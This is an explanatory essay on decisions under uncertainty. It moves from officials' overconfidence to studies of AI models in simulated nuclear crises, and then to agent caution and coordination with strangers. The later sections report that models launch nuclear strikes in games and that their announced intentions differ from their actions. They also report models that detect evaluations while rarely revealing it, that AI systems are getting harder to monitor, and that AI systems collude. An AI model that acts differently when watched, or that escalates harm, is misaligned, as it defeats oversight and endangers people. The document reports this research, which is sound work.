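The officials were also prone to false positives, meaning they too readily believed a statement put to them. Friedman asked some of them for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%.

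Two evenly matched governments with this bias might each put their chance of winning a war at 55%. In the bargaining model, this ten-point disagreement rules out a deal only if the two sides' combined losses from war would be worth less than a tenth of what they are fighting over. So a bias of average size should cause war only when both sides expect those losses to be small.

Before the survey, Friedman showed a randomly chosen group of officials how overconfident earlier groups had been and told them that nearly everyone would have done better with less certainty. The officials spent about two minutes on this explanation and scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not seen it (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. That is a good result for two minutes, but the group still did worse than someone who always says 50%, and nobody tested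 them again later.

Better calibration may not change an official's decision. Friedman advises treating a 90% judgment as closer to 60%. In the earlier example of a German planner in 1914, attacking made sense if the chance of a later war was above 47%. A planner who had been 90% sure of a later war would still attack after lowering that estimate to 60%.

The survey recorded the quick intuitions of officials who faced no penalty for wrong answers. Studies of intelligence agencies' written forecasts have given mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that American intelligence estimates of nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved. Review by colleagues and fear of criticism may make analysts more careful in their written forecasts than in their private judgments.

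The choice of questions also affects the results, because people look more overconfident when a survey contains many surprising facts. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) found overconfidence of 23.5 percentage points among students who answered eight chosen questions. Overconfidence was only about 5 points in another group, whose questions were drawn at random from a large database, though those questions also had two possible answers instead of four. Friedman found overconfidence in nearly every subset of his questions, so the bias is probably real, but its size might be quite different with other questions.

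### Overconfidence and attack

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues tested whether overconfident people are more willing to fight, which a survey cannot show, in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). About 200 people played leaders of invented countries in a dispute over diamonds, and could bargain, arm or attack. Before playing, they predicted how they would rank among all 200 players. Unbiased predictions would have averaged about 100, but players on average expected to finish well inside the top half. Those with the highest expectations tended to do worse than the others. The more overconfident players were also more likely to attack without provocation.

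The researchers measured confidence rather than assigning it at random, so a preference for fighting could have produced both the high predictions and the attacks. The players also risked far less than a real leader would. But the experiment recorded each prediction before the decision, and historians rarely have such a record for real wars.

If overconfidence leads to bad wars, it is odd that competition between states has not removed it. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) offers an explanation based on a computer simulation. Fifty states share a grid of 900 provinces, and each state has a fixed confidence factor. A state with 10 units of resources and a factor of 1.5 acts as if it had 15, so it will attack a neighbour with 14, but its real 10 units help determine whether it wins. The winner of each war takes a province from the loser.

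The states that survive to dominate the grid are usually overconfident, even though many overconfident states die out because their extra wars are against stronger opponents. When territory was all a state could lose by fighting, the typical survivor overestimated its own resources by about 60%, averaged over many versions of the model.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the success of overconfident states mainly to what they call the lottery effect. If 16 states each fight four wars at even odds, one of them will on average win all four, and its gains make later wars easier to win. Cautious states rarely get such a run. Overconfident states also tend to attack the same weak neighbour at the same time, which forces it to divide its defences.

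A third reason depends on how good the odds must look before a state attacks. If every state waits for a large advantage, unbiased states pass up wars they would probably win, and overconfidence corrects for this. If states attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states do better.

The simulation shows how a trait can spread among survivors while ruining many of those who have it. Overconfidence could have spread this way, but the simulation is not evidence that it did. The simulated states cannot form defensive alliances, and the advantage of overconfidence shrinks as fighting becomes more damaging. Johnson and colleagues do not claim that overconfidence is still an advantage today, and the model gives even less reason to expect it to be one in a nuclear war.

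### Avoiding an unknown in plain view

In other experiments, people look much more cautious. Most of those who face Ellsberg's urn prefer to bet on the colour whose odds they know. In Berger and Bosetti's *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, 80 policymakers from 49 countries chose between urns of red and black balls at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. They knew more about the contents of some urns than of others, and were generally averse to ambiguity. To test whether this came from trouble with two-stage odds, the experiment included an urn whose contents depended on a coin toss. Such trouble did not account for the aversion. Other researchers have found ambiguity aversion in business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries, farmers and children.

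Despite this aversion, people often accept or even prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. A government that expects to lose by known means might therefore welcome an untried weapon. The psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found in 1991 that people who feel expert in a subject may also prefer betting on their own judgment to a lottery with the same stated odds. A general may not see the outcome of a battle as unknown in the way the urn is. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) reviewed the research in *Ambiguity attitudes* and found mixed evidence on what causes these attitudes and how they relate to behaviour outside the laboratory.

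### Rare disasters that people have not met

In the urn experiments, people are given a description of the choice in advance. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared choosing from a description with learning by trial. They gave 100 Israeli students choices between simple gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money.

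In one problem, the students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

Much of the difference came from small samples. Students typically pressed the two buttons about 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs a tenth of the time. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its true odds implied chose the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

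Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* combined more than 70,000 choices from later experiments. In 36% of the trials in which people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one possible outcome. Choices based on experience differed from those based on description by about 10 percentage points on average, giving less weight to rare events. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe, but it nearly disappeared on the same measure when both were risky. That limits the lesson for governments, which seldom have a safe option in a crisis.

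A leader who has been through several crises that ended safely is much like the students who never drew the large loss. India's growing use of force against Pakistan since 2016 fits this pattern. Horowitz's statistics fit it less well, because nuclear states became less likely to answer challenges as their arsenals aged. Unlike the students, who saw only a harmless zero when they avoided the loss, a leader can come close enough to disaster to be frightened, as Khrushchev was over Cuba.

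Leaders have no experience of a weapon that nobody has used, so they must rely on descriptions. People who read stated odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight. But a description can have this effect only for rare outcomes that its writer thought to include.

### How the same person can be cautious and overconfident

In Ellsberg's urn experiment, the experimenter tells people that the mix of black and yellow balls is unknown. People facing real questions usually get no such warning. An analyst who reads that an enemy missile has a range of 150 km may never ask whether the enemy is carrying the export version. The same analyst could refuse to bet on the urn yet be 90% sure that an aircraft 200 km away is safe.

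Walters and colleagues tested whether drawing attention to missing information makes people less confident. Before stating their confidence in an answer, some students had to write down two things they did not know that would have helped. Overconfidence fell from 23.5 points to 15.5. Asking students for reasons another answer might be right reduced it to 17.2, but mostly by leading more of them to answer correctly rather than by making them less sure.

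With the randomly drawn questions, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. The effect was largest on topics where people had been most overconfident, such as the calories in food, and close to zero on topics where they had not been overconfident. This difference was only marginally significant, but if it holds, listing unknowns has an advantage over telling everyone to be less certain, which would make well-calibrated people underconfident.

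Walters and colleagues distinguish unknowns that people would recognise if prompted from those they could not name without learning more. The version of the missile is an unknown of the first kind, while the effect of a cavalry charge was of the second kind for Atahualpa's officers. Listing unknowns should therefore help least where people have the least experience.

The two tendencies can also combine badly. Suppose one group of advisers gives a president a plan with a list of ten unknowns, and another group gives a plan with no list. A president who dislikes ambiguity will lean towards the second plan, even if it has just as many unknowns. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which measured both tendencies in the same people, but it fits Schub's archival finding that presidents who excluded their diplomats lost the advisers most likely to mention uncertainty.

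### Judgments that nobody can score

Nearly all of Friedman's questions were about facts he could check immediately. Only 2,546 of the judgments were forecasts, and he could score most of those within months. Officials were even more overconfident about the forecasts, although those questions may have been harder.

Ten predictions can be enough to cast doubt on an official's calibration. If the official gives each one a 90% chance and is well calibrated, the probability that six or fewer come true is about 1%. Testing estimates of small probabilities takes far more cases. The six crises between India and Pakistan are barely enough to distinguish a 1% chance of nuclear war per crisis from a 5% chance. Ruling out a 5% chance at the usual 95% confidence level would take 59 similar crises without a nuclear war.

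For an event that has never happened, the best available evidence of how well officials judge is how the same kind of people do on questions with known answers. Applying that evidence to the new case is another extrapolation. Officials may well be worse at judging unprecedented events, because they have never had feedback on any. They could also be better, if the event is so plainly new that they notice what they don't know, as people do with the urn. Friedman's data cannot show which is true. A researcher could test part of the question by asking officials about recent events that were new to them, such as a weapon's first month in combat, and checking whether they were less certain about these than about familiar subjects.

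## Experiments with AI agents in simulated crises

Officials seldom write down a forecast before each move in a real crisis, but an experimenter can require an AI model to do so. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) required such forecasts from three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The records include each model's forecast from just before its opponent departed from its earlier behaviour.

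### How the games worked

Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement, then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, and the two could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

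The models chose from a menu of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the higher-scoring action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

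Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. Games that models played against themselves are not included in the wins below.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action score, no deadline | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
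| Gemini | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 changed far more than the other models. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of all six of its wins falling in the deadline games would be only about 3%. But those games also had more alarming scenarios, such as an enemy about to launch a first strike or overthrow the government, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

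### When a restrained opponent escalated

Payne judges that the models' forecasts were generally accurate in the games without deadlines. Over the whole tournament, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's score by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These errors are larger than they look, because everything from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war lies between 3 and 100 on the scale. A forecast counted as exact if it was within 50 points, so a prediction of sweeping sanctions (30) would count as exact even if the opponent launched a full-scale assault (80).

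Some of the worst failures came in games with a deadline against GPT-5.2. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. It noted that GPT-5.2 had made nuclear threats without acting on them, but added that "desperation may override those constraints". It still predicted nothing worse than a demonstration explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won the game.

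In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. For five turns it had done exactly what it announced, and Claude predicted another conventional attack. GPT-5.2 reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but forecast only a lesser nuclear threat, and the game ended in strategic nuclear war.

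The forecasters were extrapolating from a poor reference class. On each turn they saw what the opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns, none of which had been the final turn. A losing player can hold back while it still has time to recover, but holding back on the final turn guarantees defeat. A strategist could have worked this out from the rules without having seen a final turn, so in these games a simple model of incentives would have been a better guide than the opponent's record.

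These examples come from about 780,000 words of model reasoning, and anyone who searches a loser's notes afterwards is likely to find a neglected warning. Payne also acknowledges that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation and, on the same turn, threatened the enemy's cities. People in the experiments by Walters and colleagues became less confident after they listed what they did not know. Claude's admission did not lead it to hold back, though one game cannot show how common that is.

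### Accidents, concessions and two figures of 95%

GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times by accident. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of raising that action by one to three steps, and only the side affected knew that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but accidents raised both actions to all-out attacks.

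Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war once, on turn 4 of a scenario whose instructions said that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The study's other two strategic nuclear wars were accidents. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this count to show that an accurate headline about the study can still be misleading.

Payne uses the study's most quoted figure, 95%, for two different results. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, in 95% of games, and at least one side reached the score for tactical nuclear use in 95% (20 of 21). King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the signalling figure in its headline and the tactical-use figure further down.

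The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high. Threats against cities score more than 450, so they count as tactical use even though no weapon explodes. Three times, a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If neither side used one later in those games, the true number would be 17 of 21 games.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times in about 650 decisions. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that models may treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

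The set-up gave the models reasons not to concede. A side that conceded would usually lose ground, and the instructions for one scenario said that backing down would make allies defect. The menu of actions also had no option for trading concessions, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba. But a symbolic gesture scored only five points less than returning to the starting positions, so the scoring alone hardly explains why no model made one.

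### Players who found a way out

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe games that went very differently. The two analysts, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players lead Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

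League and Dawson suggest that AI players escalate because of the goals a game gives them rather than because the models are disposed to escalate. They ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's players, theirs began without assigned goals and did not choose moves from a menu, and League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. They propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, changing the goals and the type of move separately.

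In their own games, the moves were free-form throughout, so the new goal is the more likely cause of the change. Bargaining theory gives a reason to expect this, because a player who must settle a dispute on its own terms cannot compromise, and there may then be no settlement that both sides would accept. Red might therefore have escalated because it was following an instruction rather than because it misjudged the danger.

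Other simulations have produced limited escalation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which models usually kept nuclear strikes small and aimed at military operations. The most common endings were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

### Answers to single questions

Researchers can get far more data by asking a model one question at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, built the test with the company Scale AI. In about half of the scenarios, the model had to advise a real nuclear state in a crisis. It could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

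The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

Repetition could account for much of the gap between that result and Payne's games, nearly all of which included nuclear use. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it, so repetition would not explain the whole gap.

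The models often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model's recommendations included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, an inconsistency that an official who asked only once would not see.

Models also recommended a nuclear option more often when advising some countries than others, in 31% of answers for North Korea but 10% for the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited, rather than bias. Adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points, which was statistically significant for only three models. The test had no opponent and no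 expert answers for comparison. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear work.

### Asking in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether language affects the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Nine models advised an invented country, Alpha, on the last move of a ten-round contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times in each language and situation.

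When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was already winning and didn't need to launch, it launched in 40% of runs in English and 0% in Japanese. When Alpha could win only by launching, the rates were 97% and 90%. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

To find out why, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the unnecessary-launch case again and told it which language to reason in.

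| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, which is plausible but untested. The same English prompt had led to a launch in only 40% of runs before the extra instruction to reason in English was added. That instruction had nothing to do with war, yet it more than doubled the rate (top-left figure).

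GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis game without a deadline | Reached the tactical-use score in 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis game with a deadline | Reached it in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, no opponent | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One move, launching always wins | Launched in 93–100% of answers |

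The four rows vary too much to fit a single tendency to escalate, which favours League and Dawson's suggestion that the design of the game matters a great deal. But models also differ within the same design. When Alpha was already winning and the prompt was in English, GPT-5.2 launched every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

### Prompting for restraint

Small changes to a prompt may make a model less aggressive as well as more. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented nations through 14 simulated days, and found all five prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to nuclear use. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, running each version ten times.

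Telling the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its answers to nearly zero cut the score by 48%. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

The experiment is better evidence that users can steer a model than that the model is safe to use. Tension still rose over the 14 days, though by about 40% less. The researchers did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave up everything at once would have scored well. Instructions can also raise tension, as League and Dawson's order to Red apparently did.

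### What the games are evidence about

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data about language models, not people. They also think models should be expected to escalate, given the texts they learn from. The classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and writers have paid much less attention to ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they voice their doubts in private.

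This could explain why a model playing to win makes nuclear threats, but not why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently from one set-up to another when its training was the same. No one has tested the idea by training a model on different texts.

None of the studies by Payne, by Jensen and colleagues, or by Touchent included human players facing the same choices. In the war game that Schneider and colleagues ran on nuclear command systems, no group of human teams used nuclear weapons more than about a fifth of the time, but the scenario and rules differed from those in the AI studies. Payne notes that 21 games are too few to establish every finding. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested.

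Another problem is that models can often detect when they are being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It revealed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, so researchers cannot identify and discard all the affected runs by reading its answers. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

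The setup of a crisis game may make it obvious that the crisis is not real. Touchent, for example, presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly. A model that treats the crisis as fictional may launch more readily than it would in a real one, while a model that treats it as a possible safety test may launch less readily. Researchers do not know which effect is larger, so they cannot adjust their results for them.

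These doubts matter most if governments use the results to make policy. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that AI simulations should not inform consequential decisions without clear limits on how people build, validate and use them, though it is about simulated societies rather than crises. Panda and Reddie would rather have AI write scenarios and help human players think through an enemy's likely moves. League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems may soon make such decisions together, so the models are worth studying for their own sake.

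Researchers can't check the models against a real nuclear war between nuclear powers, because there has never been one. They could use historical crises instead, but the models' training data includes how those ended. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

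## How AI agents act outside their training data and in first meetings

A language model playing Napoleon can rely on the history in its training data, even when the game has departed from it. In a situation with no precedent, it can only guess, hold back or ask someone. Developers influence which it does by how they train it and score its answers.

### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores, however small *p* is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

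Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can answer 60 correctly without guessing and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40, and the other model guesses.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Average score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

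Under the usual rule, the guesser looks like the better model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model must be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then scores an average of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The last row of the table corresponds to a required confidence of 75%.

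According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human ratings also teaches models to sound sure, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Some errors begin earlier, when a model learns from a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. This result is for facts with no pattern, so the figure does not apply to a war between new kinds of opponent, which has some pattern. Still, a model that has learned to state guesses about birthdays as fact may well do the same about wars.

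### Doubt that does not show

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often language models expressed doubt without being asked to. The models hedged only 25% of their wrong answers, compared with 11% of their right ones. Hedging was a poor guide to accuracy, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, as were 40% of unhedged ones.

Some of the questions left out what they were about, so a model had to request clarification or choose a meaning. The models' answers to these questions were wrong 52% of the time. Only 27 of 471 such answers (about 6%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first. The rest were like an analyst's assessment of an enemy missile made without asking which version the enemy is carrying. This part of the study was exploratory, and the error rates depend on the choice of questions.

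Forecasts of events with no past cases are even harder to check. Researchers usually score AI forecasters on questions whose answers are known fairly soon, and many of these concern familiar kinds of events, such as elections. In Perry World House and RAND's collection, Fearon points out that military planners generally want predictions for which there can be no real test data. He argues that AGI might improve their simulations, but that it would be very hard to tell whether its forecasts were better or highly misleading. A scoring rule that penalises overconfidence cannot help directly, because applying it requires knowing the right answer.

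### Subtracting a penalty for thin data

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses rewards to learn which actions work well. In the offline version, it learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try anything new. An agent that simply picks the action with the best average in the record will often pick one that did well by luck.

Suppose 20 actions are each really worth 10, the results of a single try have a standard deviation of 10, and the record contains four tries of each action. The highest of the 20 averages will typically be about 19. An agent that picks the action with that average will therefore expect about 19 and get 10 on average. Choosing the best-looking of many poorly measured options is enough to cause this mistake, even without a bias towards optimism. A government that picks the most promising of 20 untried plans has the same problem.

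A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the data grow. In this example, the penalty is 10 divided by the square root of the number of tries.

| Action | Tries | Average reward | Penalty | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Novel | 4 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The agent chooses the familiar action, even though the novel one has the higher average. If the novel action kept its average of 12, it would overtake the familiar one after 12 tries. The penalty is infinite for an action that nobody has tried, so this agent would never be the first to use a new weapon.

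### An agent that asks a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. The agent considers many models of how the world works and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. It keeps enough of the most probable models to cover, say, 95% of its belief. Then it looks for the plan with the best worst case across those models, much as a maxmin planner does with a set of priors.

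Before acting, the agent estimates how well the mentor would do, using one model of the world and one of the mentor, both drawn at random with more probable models favoured. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin.

Suppose results are scored from 0 to 1, the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2, and the mentor would achieve 0.8. If all the agent's models predict that its own plan would achieve 0.7, the agent defers 5% of the time. If one of them instead predicts 0.3, the worst case falls to 0.3 and the agent defers 25% of the time. The agent is therefore more likely to ask for help when plausible models disagree.

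Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking the mentor for help. They also prove that, for any event within a chosen limit of complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designers could not have described the event. This partly addresses the problem of outcomes nobody has listed.

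The proofs assume that the true description of the world is among the agent's models, and the full calculation is too large to carry out in practice. The mentor can also still cause the unprecedented event. In a first war with a new kind of enemy, a human mentor might have no more relevant experience than the agent.

### What caution costs

If the novel action in the table is worth 12, the pessimistic agent gets 2 less every time it chooses the familiar one, and it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

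An agent that takes enough models seriously will find one in which every plan fails completely. Cohen and Hutter's agent always defers to a human mentor in that case. This works if the mentor has time to decide, but in a fast crisis the agent could end up doing nothing while it waits.

An opponent can also exploit caution it can predict. In the earlier example of two sides bargaining over a territory, a side that planned for its worst case would accept a share of 0.2, while one that planned for the average case would hold out for 0.4. A rival that knows an AI plans for its worst case can therefore offer it half as much. The rival also has a reason to keep its own forces secret, so that the AI stays unsure of its chances. The AI could commit to refusing low offers, but that would restore some of the risk of war that its caution had removed.

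### Agents that have met only themselves

Many game-playing agents learn through self-play, practising against or alongside copies of themselves. Cross-play pairs agents that trained separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains why a cooperative agent can do well in self-play but badly in cross-play.

In one game, two strangers must each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine and earns 1 every time. Two agents that trained this way separately will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that strangers can tell apart from the rest.

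Other-play is a training method that leads agents to choose this lever. It randomly relabels the equivalent options for each player during practice, so the players cannot rely on an arbitrary label.

Hu and colleagues then tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. The table shows average scores. The "extra task" trained agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable.

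| Training | With itself | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents were skilled, but each had its own code for hints. One used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Such mismatches did not show up in the agents' scores when they played with copies of themselves.

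Twenty members of a board-game club also played with two of the bots, averaging 15.75 points with the best other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. But *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, the other-play method's score fell from 23.98 with itself to 17.36 with separately trained agents.

### Language models and unfamiliar partners

Earlier in 2026, Hayler and colleagues found that language models such as GPT-5.2 coordinated badly with strangers even in simple tasks. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models do much better. The researchers gave each model up to two hours to write and revise a game-playing program. The model could test its program only with copies of that program, but it knew the program would have to work with strangers.

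In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 when paired with copies of themselves and −81 when paired with each other. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with copies of themselves and 172 with each other. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

The improvement has at least two possible causes. The models are newer, and they could revise their programs, whereas Hayler and colleagues had asked for a finished program in one attempt. In Chirra and colleagues' tests, revision seemed essential for consistently good results.

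Their Hanabi results show that there are degrees of unfamiliarity.

| Player | With itself | With separate runs of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows human players' conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training, an older method | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, an older method | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
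| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The first method does almost perfectly with separate runs of itself but fails with the convention-following bot, so separately trained agents can still be too alike to count as strangers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) studies this problem by examining how robust such methods are to details of their implementation. Giving Claude the conventions in writing greatly helped it play with the bot that used them, but not with the bots trained on human games.

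Chirra and colleagues also varied the goal. When they asked models to write programs that scored as high as possible with copies of themselves, the more capable models' programs scored higher, but the gap between their scores with copies and with strangers was wider. The more capable models did better with strangers when that was the goal. Greater ability therefore does not automatically make an agent easier to work with.

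The models may have coordinated partly because they learned from similar text, and this shared background knowledge could have helped them choose the same conventions. They had far more in common than the Spaniards and Incas did at Cajamarca. But the models probably did not just repeat memorized solutions. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, yet its programs beat the older methods, and the models also did well in two newly designed kitchens.

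### First encounters between AI powers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures between AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when their aims are compatible but they fail to act together, and they conflict when their aims clash. They collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense, as in the report's case study of algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market.

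Hanabi and the cooking game test only whether players can coordinate. The players share one score, know the rules and gain nothing by lying. Two AI powers might hide their strength, disagree about the rules and want the same territory or computing power. Good scores in Hanabi are therefore almost no evidence that two AI powers would avoid war. The old failures don't show that they would fight either, because rival governments can usually talk before they act, while the Hanabi players could communicate only through the game. Payne's crisis games include conflict, but under invented rules and without real losses.

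The games do support a modest warning that if a military tests its AI agents only against copies of themselves, it could miss a misunderstanding that arises when they first meet a foreign system.

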